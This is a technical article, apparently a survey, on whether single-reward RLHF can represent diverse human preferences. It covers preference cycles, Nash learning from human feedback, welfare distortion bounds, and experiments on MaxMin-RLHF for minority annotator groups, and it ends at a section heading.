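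Some set of scores fits every pair if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons (Xing 2026, *Attention Limited Reward Learning*). Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.05 = 0.55. Three responses must meet one such condition, and ten responses, all compared with one another, must meet 36 independent ones. Some mixtures meet every condition, such as two equal groups with exactly opposite rewards. Their choices average to 50% on every pair, so giving every response the same score fits perfectly, though it describes neither group.

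Statisticians therefore treat a mixture as a separate model. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) defines the simplest version, which has two types of user, a set of scores for each type, and the share of users belonging to each. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the field, such mixtures still lack efficient fitting algorithms with proven convergence.

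The misfit contradicts a premise of the impossibility proof, but single-reward RLHF still can't match the preferences of two groups whose rewards differ by more than a constant.

A single score can also fit poorly when everyone agrees. Xing considers people who all value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, but who look closely only when comparing B with C. They might choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the higher-valued option in every pair. But the Bradley-Terry model requires the log-odds of A over B and B over C to sum to those of A over C. Here they don't, and the fitted model ranks B first.

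### When majorities form a cycle

In the mixture above, the best fit is off by a few percentage points but still ranks the responses correctly. When preferences form a Condorcet cycle, no single score can match the majority on every pair. Suppose one-third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A score that agreed with all three majorities would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible however big the reward model is and whatever link it uses between scores and choices.

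Each response wins half its comparisons overall, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual split is two to one. With equal rewards, the optimal policy is the reference policy for any value of β, so RLHF doesn't change the model's answers to this prompt.

The result changes if the groups are slightly unequal. With shares of 36%, 32% and 32%, in the same order, the fitted reward drops by about 0.05 from A to B and again from B to C. Starting from a uniform reference policy, the trained model answers A 52% of the time at β = 0.1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.01, even though 64% of annotators prefer C to A.

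In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if there are no ties, a score that agrees with every majority exists exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. Without a cycle, some response must beat all the others, so we can give it the highest score, set it aside and repeat with the rest. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every trio is enough to rule out cycles.

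### How often should cycles occur?

Liu and colleagues claim that cycles are almost unavoidable when there are many responses. They first assume that each of m labelers independently draws a ranking of n responses, with every ranking equally likely, an assumption that voting theorists call impartial culture. For three or more labelers, they prove that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ n)

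where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. They conclude that a reward model will, with high probability, be unable to capture human preferences accurately.

Cycles are uncommon with only three responses. Three random rankings produce a cycle 5.6% of the time. The formula in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) implies a rate of 8.8% for a very large number of voters. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle.

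A cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. We can divide 30 responses into ten separate trios, and under impartial culture the rankings within one trio are independent of those within another. If each trio has an 8.8% chance of a cycle, the probability that at least one of the ten has a cycle is 60%. With 300 responses, which make 100 trios, it is 99.99%. *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (2026) cites a 1981 proof of a stronger result, that with many voters, the probability of a single cycle running through all the responses tends to one as the number of responses grows.

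However, under impartial culture, every pair of responses is tied in expectation, and majorities arise only by chance. Among a million annotators, a typical majority would be around 50.05%. A reward model that treated every pair as a tie would fail to reproduce the cycles, but it would predict the share of annotators who prefer each response almost perfectly.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model so that it does not rely on uniform rankings. In this model, each response has a positive weight λ, and a labeler builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next response from those left with probability proportional to its weight. The bound keeps its exponential form, but the constants now depend on the number of labelers and on how far apart the weights can be.

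This extension is less damaging to reward models than it looks. A lemma in the same paper shows that a Luce ranking is equivalent to giving each response an independent random waiting time, with rate λ, and sorting the responses by who arrives first. The chance that response i comes before response j is then

λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j)

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward log λ. In a large Luce population, one reward therefore reproduces every percentage, and unless weights are equal there are no cycles at all. The cycles in the theorem appear because a fixed number of labelers rank an ever larger number of responses, so that somewhere among them the small sample gets a few majorities wrong.

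When the weights correspond to rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the population's majorities are consistent, at 55%, 55% and 60%. A random panel of three labelers still produces a cycle 5.2% of the time, but a panel of a thousand would almost never do so. Liu and colleagues defend the fixed panel by arguing that real projects have few labelers and practically unlimited responses. That describes the data fairly, but these cycles are sampling error, so they give little reason to think that a single score can't represent the population's preferences.

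Real preferences have structure that neither model includes, and that structure can make cycles either less or more likely. Suppose every user has a favourite length of summary and likes a summary less the further it is from that length. Then nobody ranks medium last out of short, medium and long. Most people can prefer short to medium only if most people rank short first, in which case short also beats long. The same holds for long, so no cycle is possible. But the three groups in the earlier cycle produce two-to-one majorities that no amount of extra labeling would remove. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) also describes a distribution of rankings under which a majority winner, meaning a response that beats every other, is even less likely than under uniform rankings. Random rankings therefore can't establish how often cycles occur in real preferences, which has to be measured.

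### What the data show

The largest body of relevant human votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Xing applied the loop test to 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. No set of scores could represent 4.2% of the log-odds, measured as a share of their total squared size, whereas sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but very small. After a rough correction for noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per vote. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06. No single trio of models formed a clear cycle.

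Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between related models are more one-sided than the models' scores imply. Llama 3 70B beats the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against the same other models imply 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds are 1.37 times what the scores predict. The researchers use choice theory to explain this, arguing that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so a small advantage decides more votes.

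Here the scores fail to match the percentages, but the mismatch doesn't involve cycles. Multiplying a score gap by 1.37 changes the size of a majority but not its direction, and correcting for the effect barely changes the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues also report that models built to represent cycles predict new votes hardly any better than ordinary scores do.

Arena ranks models, though, while a reward model ranks responses to one prompt. A cycle among models could arise because different models do well on different prompts, even if a single reward function perfectly fit the comparisons on every prompt. Averaging over prompts could also hide cycles among responses to the same prompt. Bakshi and colleagues therefore treat poor fit in reward models as a hypothesis that their data don't test.

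Other recent papers look for cycles in the judgments of language models or in performance measures, rather than in populations of people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports how often language models acting as judges contradict themselves when comparing three answers to a question: 4.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would do so 25% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that such contradictions may come from one model switching between several orderings, each of them consistent. This is the same mechanism as with the three groups, but within a single system. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length as voters, and found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test. It tried every trio of measures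 and counted a subject if any trio produced a cycle, so the high figure doesn't show how often annotators would produce one.

Researchers sometimes construct cycles to test a method. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses responses rated separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and selects trios in which A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third. Developers who find cycles in their own data may remove them. The training pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or down-weights comparisons that form a cycle and contradict a trusted reward model. This makes sense if the cycle comes from labeling errors, but it could also erase a genuine three-way disagreement.

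Measuring cycles directly would require many people to compare the same three or more responses to the same prompt, because a small panel can produce cycles by chance even when the population has none.

### Choosing answers without a score

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Because it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent both cycles and rankings. It is also less sensitive to which responses are in the data, because adding C to the comparisons doesn't change the share of people who prefer A to B.

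A preference model doesn't by itself determine what the language model should answer, so Munos and colleagues define a game. Two policies each answer the prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its response. The aim is to find the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

An opponent can always force an even contest by copying π, so no policy can have a worst-case win rate above one half. By the minimax theorem, some policy achieves one half. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

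In the three-group cycle, suppose a policy answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. It wins with probability ½ + (c − b)/6 against an opponent that always answers A, ½ + (a − c)/6 against one that always answers B, and ½ + (b − a)/6 against one that always answers C. All three win probabilities are at least ½ only if c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a, which makes a, b and c equal. The equilibrium policy therefore gives each answer one-third of the time. A model that always answered A would lose to C two-thirds of the time.

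Voting theorists have known this solution for decades as a maximal lottery, a randomised choice that no other choice beats on average. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Kreweras and its systematic development to Fishburn. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that the game's optimal policy is the maximal lottery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that it is also called the von Neumann winner.

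When group sizes change, the equilibrium changes less abruptly than the response that maximises the pooled reward. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people whose combined preferences form a near-perfect cycle. Maximising the reward always produces one response if one type is slightly less common than the others, and a different response if it is slightly more common. In both cases, the equilibrium still chooses each response about one-third of the time.

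Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward. If the model always answers A, the best reply is C. The best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so training against the latest version of the model can cycle through the three answers without settling. Munos and colleagues use an opponent that blends the current policy with the starting one, and prove that in a simplified setting the trained policy converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in simple self-play, adds a stabilising step, and tests the method on language models.

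### What the minority gets

Nash learning preserves diversity only when there is no majority winner. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, its equilibrium is a single response exactly when one response beats every other by majority, even if the margin is only 51 to 49. In the two-group example, A wins 72.8% of the comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always answers A and group 2 never gets B.

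Nash learning can leave the minority worse off than a single pooled reward would. When 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, single-reward RLHF with a weak KL penalty usually gives B, the compromise answer. Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives A, which 40% of annotators ranked last.

Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of a majority winner tends to zero as the number of responses grows, and infer that Nash learning is likely to preserve minority preferences. Like their result on cycles, the proof assumes random rankings from a fixed number of labelers. But in a large Luce population with unequal weights, the response with the highest weight is a majority winner, and another theorem in their paper implies that Nash learning and RLHF both collapse onto it.

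A KL penalty softens the result. With a penalty of weight β on each player, the equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π) / β)

In the two-group example with a uniform reference policy, the regularised Nash policy's log-odds of answering A are 0.228/β. At β = 0.1 it answers B 9% of the time, while single-reward RLHF answers B about once in 19,000 tries. The β values in the two methods aren't really comparable, because a win probability can't exceed 1 while a reward can be any size. At β = 0.01 the regularised Nash policy also hardly ever answers B.

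Even when there is no majority winner, the mixture needn't reflect how many people favour each answer. If the groups in the cycle that favour A, B and C have shares of 49%, 30% and 21%, the equilibrium without a penalty answers A 58% of the time, B 2% and C 40%. The group that favours B is larger than the group that favours C but gets its favourite one-twentieth as often, because B's probability in this game equals the margin by which C beats A, which is two percentage points (51% to 49%).

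## Can anonymous comparisons show what would serve people best?

Reward models and Nash learning both start from the share of people who prefer each response in a pair. That share doesn't measure how much anyone cares, so in general it can't show which response has the higher average welfare. The worst-case loss in average welfare is known, and developers can reduce the loss by recording a little more about each annotator.

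### What an even split hides

Suppose annotators split 50:50 between A and B. They might all be indifferent, or they might form two equal camps with strong and opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that the data look the same in both cases if each person makes only one comparison. Other populations could also produce the same data.

| Population, by reward gap in favour of A | Comparisons that A wins | Average gap in favour of A |
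|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Half at +4, half at −4 | 50% | 0 |
| 67.6% at +1, 32.4% at −4 | 50% | −0.62 |
| Everyone at +0.143 | 53.6% | +0.143 |
| 60% at +2, 40% at −4 | 53.6% | −0.40 |

The first two populations have the same average welfare, so confusing them matters to a developer who also wants to avoid very unequal outcomes, but not to one who cares only about the average.

The last two rows show that comparisons can fail to reveal even which answer is better on average. In the final row, A wins 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 53.6% of the comparisons, but the average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so people are better off on average with B. A reward model fits this pair perfectly, with a gap of 0.143 in favour of A. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, the trained model answers A 81% of the time. The same shift toward A would be an improvement for the population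 in the row above.

### Why the curve matters

The problem comes from the shape of the link function F, which turns a reward gap into a probability of choosing A. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that, unless F is linear, two populations can have the same win rates but different average welfare.

If F increases smoothly but isn't a straight line, there are two gaps, a and b, for which the average of F(a) and F(b) differs from F at their midpoint. When a population is split evenly between a and b, some other gap d gives the same win rate, so a population in which everyone has gap d produces the same data. But d isn't the midpoint of a and b, so the two populations have different average gaps.

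With a linear link, F(t) = ½ + ct, the pooled win rate would be ½ + c times the average gap, so anyone could work out average welfare from the comparisons. But probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a link can be linear only over a limited range of gaps. The logistic function is nearly linear for weak preferences. At a gap of 0.5 it gives 62.2%, close to the 62.5% given by its tangent at zero. At a gap of 4 it gives 98.2%, while the tangent would give an impossible 150%. People with strong preferences therefore count for less in the pooled win rate than they should in a measure of average welfare.

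Other ways of collecting preferences avoid this nonlinearity. Gölz and colleagues cite a 2011 observation by Caragiannis and Procaccia about a simpler model, in which each person votes for one option with a probability equal to its utility. The number of votes an option receives is then an unbiased estimate of its total utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression on utilities also recovers the average, even when the data don't show who supplied each number. Developers could ask annotators for ratings instead of comparisons, but people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, and they may use the scale differently, so one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 9.

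### How much welfare can a method lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage. They give each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that

P(person prefers A to B) = σ(κ · (u(A) − u(B)))

The sharpness κ (β in their paper) measures how reliably choices follow utilities. A reward gap is κ times a utility gap, so κ must be at least the largest reward gap in the population.

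Write W(π) for the average utility of a policy π, and π_f for the policy that method f learns from unlimited comparisons. The distortion of the method is

distortion(f) = max over populations of [ max over π of W(π) / W(π_f) ]

A distortion of 1 means the method never loses any of the achievable welfare, and a distortion of 2 means it can lose half.

For the 60:40 population, we can set κ = 4 and suppose that the larger group values A at 0.5 and B at 0, while the smaller group values A at 0 and B at 1. The averages are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so a model that always answers A falls short of the best average by a factor of 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33. If the larger group instead valued A at 1 and B at 0.5, the comparisons would be the same, but the factor would be 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17. The factor therefore depends on each person's zero point, which comparisons don't reveal either.

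### The bounds

The main bounds use one fact about the logistic curve. Between gaps of 0 and κ, the curve lies below its tangent at zero and above the straight line that joins its two ends. The ratio of the two slopes is

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

The ratio D(κ) is close to 1 when κ is small and close to κ/2 when κ is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(κ), however many people take part.

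The proof builds a population in which either response is equally likely to win any comparison. For example, let κ be log 99, or about 4.6, so that a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of cases. Suppose there are 100 responses, and one is special. For 18.7% of people, the special response is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. For everyone else, the special response is worth 0 and the others are worth 0.1 each. The small group's strong preference exactly offsets the large group's weak one, so every pair splits 50:50. The special response has an average utility of 0.187 and each of the others 0.081, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. A method can only guess, and the special response has 2.27 times the utility that a guess achieves on average. With more responses and an even weaker majority preference, this factor approaches D(κ), which is 2.34.

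Nash learning attains this bound. Its equilibrium policy at least ties with every other policy in pairwise comparisons, including the policy π* with the highest average welfare. Replacing the logistic curve with the two straight lines turns that tie into an inequality between averages:

0 ≤ κ · [ ¼ · W(π_Nash) − ℓ · W(π*) ]

Here ℓ is the slope of the line joining the curve's ends. Rearranging gives W(π*) / W(π_Nash) ≤ 1/(4ℓ), which is D(κ).

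RLHF without a KL penalty picks the response with the highest Borda score. The proof has to use the straight lines twice, once to compare that response with a randomly drawn one and once to compare it with the best one, which gives an upper limit of D(κ)².

| Sharpness κ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, D(κ), attained by Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty, D(κ)² |
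|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion is strictly above D(κ), and at least about κ when κ is large. The distortion therefore grows somewhere between linearly and quadratically in κ, and in the worst case RLHF does at most about half as well as Nash learning.

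### What a KL limit changes

Gölz and colleagues also analyse training with a cap on the KL divergence from the reference policy, and prove that any policy produced by a KL penalty is also optimal under some cap. They compare each method with the best policy that the same cap allows. Nash learning's guarantee of D(κ) still holds for every reference policy and every cap, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in κ.

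The construction has three responses, A, B and C. Suppose κ is 10. One person in 5,000 values B at 1 and A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Against C, B wins 2.5 times in 10,000 and A only 2.2 times. If A and B each account for one response in 50,000 in the comparison set and C accounts for the rest, these rare wins decide the order, and the reward model puts B above A.

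Now suppose the reference policy splits its answers between A and B and hardly ever produces C. A moderate cap lets training choose freely between A and B but keeps C rare. RLHF moves nearly all the probability to B, which has an average utility of 0.0002, even though A's is 0.1, 500 times as high. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, no finite bound holds for RLHF at any κ.

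The example only works because the annotators' comparisons focus on a response that the model almost never gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch between the comparison data and the model's responses causes the exponential loss. For RLHF with clipped rewards, they find that the distortion grows like κB, ignoring logarithmic factors, in a representative range of KL penalties. Here B bounds the log-ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. With no mismatch, the distortion is at most a constant times κ, which is the best possible rate. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

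A developer who samples the compared responses from the reference model meets this condition, but one who reuses a public dataset of other models' answers may not. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ. That seems a fair correction to the exponential result, though a guarantee "up to a constant" can still be loose. For example, at κ = 4.6, a guarantee of three times the optimal bound would allow a loss of 7.

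### Worst cases and ordinary data

No population can make Nash learning's distortion exceed 2.34, and some populations make every method do about that badly. This is a worst case, not an estimate of how much a method loses on real users. The populations that produce it are finely balanced. If the small group in the 100-response example grew from 18.7% to 25%, the special response would win 54% of its comparisons against every other response, and both RLHF and Nash learning would find it.

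Brodkey and colleagues prove a bound that improves as people agree more. Let R be the difference between the average utility if each person received their own favourite response and the average utility W* of the best shared policy. Given unlimited data, any policy that no other policy beats on average satisfies

W(π) ≥ W* − (D(κ) − 1) · R

Suppose 95% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 5% have the reverse utilities. Then R is 0.05, and at κ = 4.6 the distortion is at most 1.08, compared with 2.34 under the general bound. When people are sharply divided, R is large, and the bound that uses R may be no better than the general one.

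Strong feelings in a small group weaken the general guarantee for everyone, because κ must cover the largest gap. In Shirali and colleagues' example of a response that a tenth of users find offensive, that gap is 10.5, and the guarantee only limits the loss to a factor of 5.25. If everyone values the response they like less at 0, always giving the offensive response loses a factor of 2.33.

There is little evidence from real ratings. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured welfare with ratings they had held out. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under the researchers' own method, which uses each user's group memberships and can give different groups different coffees. Distortion was measured against each group's own best choice, so the 1.28 includes the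 loss from giving everyone the same mixture of coffees as well as any loss from not knowing how strongly people feel.

Gölz and colleagues also apply their bounds to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be about κ times less useful on average than another model on the list. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the guarantees that need independent draws don't apply. Nobody has shown that the actual leaderboard has such an error, but the votes can't rule it out.

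### Two answers from the same person

The simplest extra information is which answers came from the same annotator. Suppose each person compares A and B twice and answers independently each time. The two answers agree 50.3% of the time if everyone has a gap of +0.143, but 86.0% of the time in the population with 60% at +2 and 40% at −4. Repeating the question once therefore distinguishes two populations that produced identical anonymous data.

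But people remember what they just said, so the second answer may repeat the first. Even with independent answers, a fixed number of repeats doesn't determine the average gap exactly without further assumptions. For example, two answers per person give the mean and variance of people's choice probabilities, but the average gap depends on the whole distribution.

The training method also has to use the link between comparisons made by the same person. If people supply two or more comparisons each, the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues no longer applies to every method, but it still applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. RLHF and Nash learning are both such methods, so recording annotators' identities without changing the training method does not improve the worst case. Maximising average welfare sometimes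 requires choosing such a response, even though avoiding it seems sensible, as in the 60:40 example, where B loses the vote but is the better answer.

Researchers get more from linked answers by assuming that different questions have something in common. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person has a vector of weights on the features of a response, that all these vectors have length 1, and that people always choose the response they value more. It also assumes that the data collector can generate pairs of responses that differ in any direction in the feature space. Under these assumptions, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights. The number of people needed to estimate its average, spread and similar quantities grows only polynomially with the number of features and the accuracy required. A developer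 could then maximise average utility minus a penalty for its spread, or any other function of the distribution.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, as Halpern and colleagues report, reach a similar conclusion for people who answer according to the Bradley-Terry model and whose utilities are linear in features. They find that a developer can't determine from one comparison per person which of two responses is better by a more egalitarian standard, but that two comparisons per person identify the distribution of preferences under mild structural conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites their work as a reason to collect richer feedback than binary labels.

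### When one comparison is enough

Ge and colleagues also prove that a single comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average welfare. This is consistent with the lower bound because the two results rest on different assumptions. A small example shows which assumption explains the difference.

Suppose response A differs from response B only in being one unit ahead on the first of two features. Group 1 makes up 60% of people and has weights (0.5, 0.87), and group 2 has weights (−1, 0). A wins 60% of the comparisons, although the average reward difference between A and B is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1. The collector then shows other people, who each answer one question, pairs in which one response leads on the first feature but trails on the second. That response gets 60% of the votes until its deficit reaches 0.58 of its lead, when group 1 switches and its share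 falls to zero. Group 1 must therefore care 1.73 times as much about the second feature as about the first, and since its weight vector has length 1, its weight on the first is 0.5. No change in the second feature affects group 2's votes, so all of its weight is on the first. The collector can now compute the average difference of −0.1.

The length of 1 is essential because it means that everyone cares equally strongly overall, so a person who is nearly indifferent on one pair must care more about something else. The population used for the lower bound breaks this rule, since most of its members care little about any of the responses. The choice of questions also matters. Ge and colleagues note earlier results showing that, with the same kind of linear utilities but a fixed set of data, no method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the best average welfare.

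One comparison per person still doesn't show how much preferences vary, because two equally large groups with opposite weights split 50:50 on every question, whatever they disagree about.

### Graded answers, best of three and response times

Annotators usually have to choose A or B even if they have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether observed disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, from other answers that the forced choice hides, or from both. A "no preference" button would distinguish an indifferent population from one split into two opposed camps. It wouldn't help with the 60:40 population, where everyone has a preference. Those annotators would need to report how strong their preference is. If they marked a preference as strong whenever the gap exceeded 3, 40% would report a strong preference for B and nobody would report one for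 A.

Ge and colleagues prove that one such question per person identifies the whole distribution of weights, if people answer only when their preference exceeds a threshold and the other assumptions of the linear model hold. Many preference datasets already include labels such as "strong" and "weak". Applying the theorem to these labels means treating them as measurements against a threshold, which becomes unreliable if some people call every preference strong and others call hardly any strong.

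Asking for the best of three responses also reveals two of the same person's preferences together, since someone who picks A prefers it to both B and C. Suppose half of a population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50:50, as it would in a population where all six rankings were equally common. But best-of-three choices distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first would pick B and a third of people in the second would. Halpern and colleagues report a related theorem by Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues. In a model where choices come from unobserved utilities, and under suitable structural conditions, best-of-three choices identify essentially everything about the distribution of utilities, which pairwise choices do not.

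Recording response times takes no extra effort from annotators, and the time a person takes over a comparison can indicate how strongly they prefer one answer. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Echenique, Fallah and co-authors on using response times to estimate preferences. This approach requires a stable relation between speed and strength of preference. With long answers from a language model, reading speed and text length would also affect the timing, and a developer would have to separate those effects from the preference itself.

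### What more data can't settle

The lower bound that applies to every method assumes that each person makes only one comparison. That assumption fits a chatbot whose users each rate a single answer, but not InstructGPT, whose contractors each ranked many sets of responses. Ge and colleagues observe that developers typically collect such datasets without keeping annotator identifiers. Where the same people label many pairs, this part of the impossibility arises because the dataset doesn't record who labeled each pair, and adding annotator identifiers would remove much of it.

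However, no number of choices can determine the scale on which to add up different people's utilities. The Bradley-Terry model treats more consistent choices as a sign of stronger preferences. Suppose the 40% in the reversal example are just more careful than the others, with a true gap of −2 and twice the sharpness. They would make the same choices as people with a gap of −4, but the average gap would be 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4, so A would be the better answer. The positive results avoid this problem by assuming a common sharpness, weights of equal length or a shared threshold.

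Knowing every person's utilities wouldn't remove the conflict in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem either. If the gap really is −4, a developer who knew them and wanted to maximize average welfare would choose B, and 60% of people would still prefer A.

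## What do experiments show about minority groups and real disagreement?

In experiments with simulated annotators, the reward model often contradicts the preferences of a group that supplies few of the comparisons. Real annotators disagree often, but it is hard to tell whether their preferences differ in lasting ways or their answers are inconsistent. When 530 people tried a model tuned to their own preferences, they liked it only slightly better than one tuned on everybody's.

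### Film reviews with GPT-2

In the paper that contains the theorem, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews, with 80% of the comparisons coming from a majority that always prefers the more positive review and 20% from a minority that always prefers the shorter one. A sentiment classifier and a length count supplied the labels, so no people took part. After standard RLHF with one reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive but wordy reviews. After MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for whichever group is worst off, it wrote short, positive reviews.

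This is weak evidence of impossibility because the two groups' preferences are compatible. A review can be both positive and short, and neither simulated group cares about the other's criterion. The MaxMin model shows that one policy can satisfy both groups. That policy is also optimal for a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, so a single reward could have produced it.

Pooling doesn't explain why the minority did so badly. By the Borda theorem, an ideal pooled reward would rank reviews by 0.8 times their percentile for positivity plus 0.2 times their percentile for brevity. A review at the 95th percentile on both would score 0.95, and an equally positive one at the 10th percentile for brevity would score 0.78, so among equally positive reviews, shorter ones would score higher. Perhaps the reward model fitted the rarer signal poorly, or policy training stopped once the sentiment was high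 enough. Either way, the minority's criterion got too little weight, which is a different problem from a conflict that no reward could settle.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried their method on a grid world in which a vehicle must deliver goods to two groups. The MaxMin route serves both groups, so their aims are compatible here too.

### Opposite instructions with Tulu2-7B

The larger experiment comes closer to a real conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play the annotators and gave it written instructions in three opposed pairs:

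- choose the response that an elementary school student could easily understand, or the one that only a PhD student in the field could understand;
- choose the concise response, or the very informative one;
- choose the friendly, witty response, or the unfriendly one.

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. For the first pair of instructions, the researchers varied the ratio of the two groups and measured how often a single reward model picked the response each group preferred. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

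| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Plain average | Average weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10:1, the reward model ranks the response the minority rejected above the one the minority chose more than half the time. Every accuracy is a multiple of 1/250, which suggests 250 test pairs per group and a standard error of about three points. The drop in minority accuracy is far too large to be noise, but the majority's five-point gain is much less certain.

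Most of the minority's loss in accuracy has already happened at 2:1. This fits the theory, because on a disputed pair even a small majority decides which response gets the higher reward, and a larger majority only widens the gap in reward. The total accuracy the paper reports is an unweighted average across groups, and it falls steadily as the imbalance grows. But if the test users came in the same proportions as the training users, total accuracy would be about the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, with more of the errors falling on the smaller group.

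The two groups' preferences are also less opposed than their instructions. If the groups disagreed on every pair, each pair the reward model got right for one group would be wrong for the other, and the two accuracies would add up to 1. At a 1:1 ratio they add up to 1.37. Assuming both groups judged the same kind of pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them, probably because one response was simply better.

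Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B on these rewards and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original's, judging by each group's instruction. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. In each pair of columns, the second group is the minority.

| Training | School student | PhD student | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
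|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |
| MaxMin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |

MaxMin beats the 10:1 model by 10 to 15 points for all three minorities and does no worse for the majorities. But each win rate is based on only 50 prompts, so the standard error is about seven points for each rate and about ten for the difference between two rates. Averaged over the three minorities, MaxMin's lead is 12 points, or roughly two standard errors, which is suggestive at best, especially because all three tests used the same prompts.

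The comparison may also be unfair. Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of users in the data they used to learn the separate rewards, and they report only one MaxMin result per pair of instructions. If the MaxMin model was trained on balanced data, the right comparison is with the 1:1 model, and MaxMin's average lead for the second group shrinks to about four points. Part of MaxMin's apparent benefit would then come from collecting equal numbers of labels from each group.

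The method sorted all the users into the correct groups within four rounds, without being told who belonged where. This was an easy case, since there were only two kinds of user and each followed one fixed sentence.

### When the prompt states the preference

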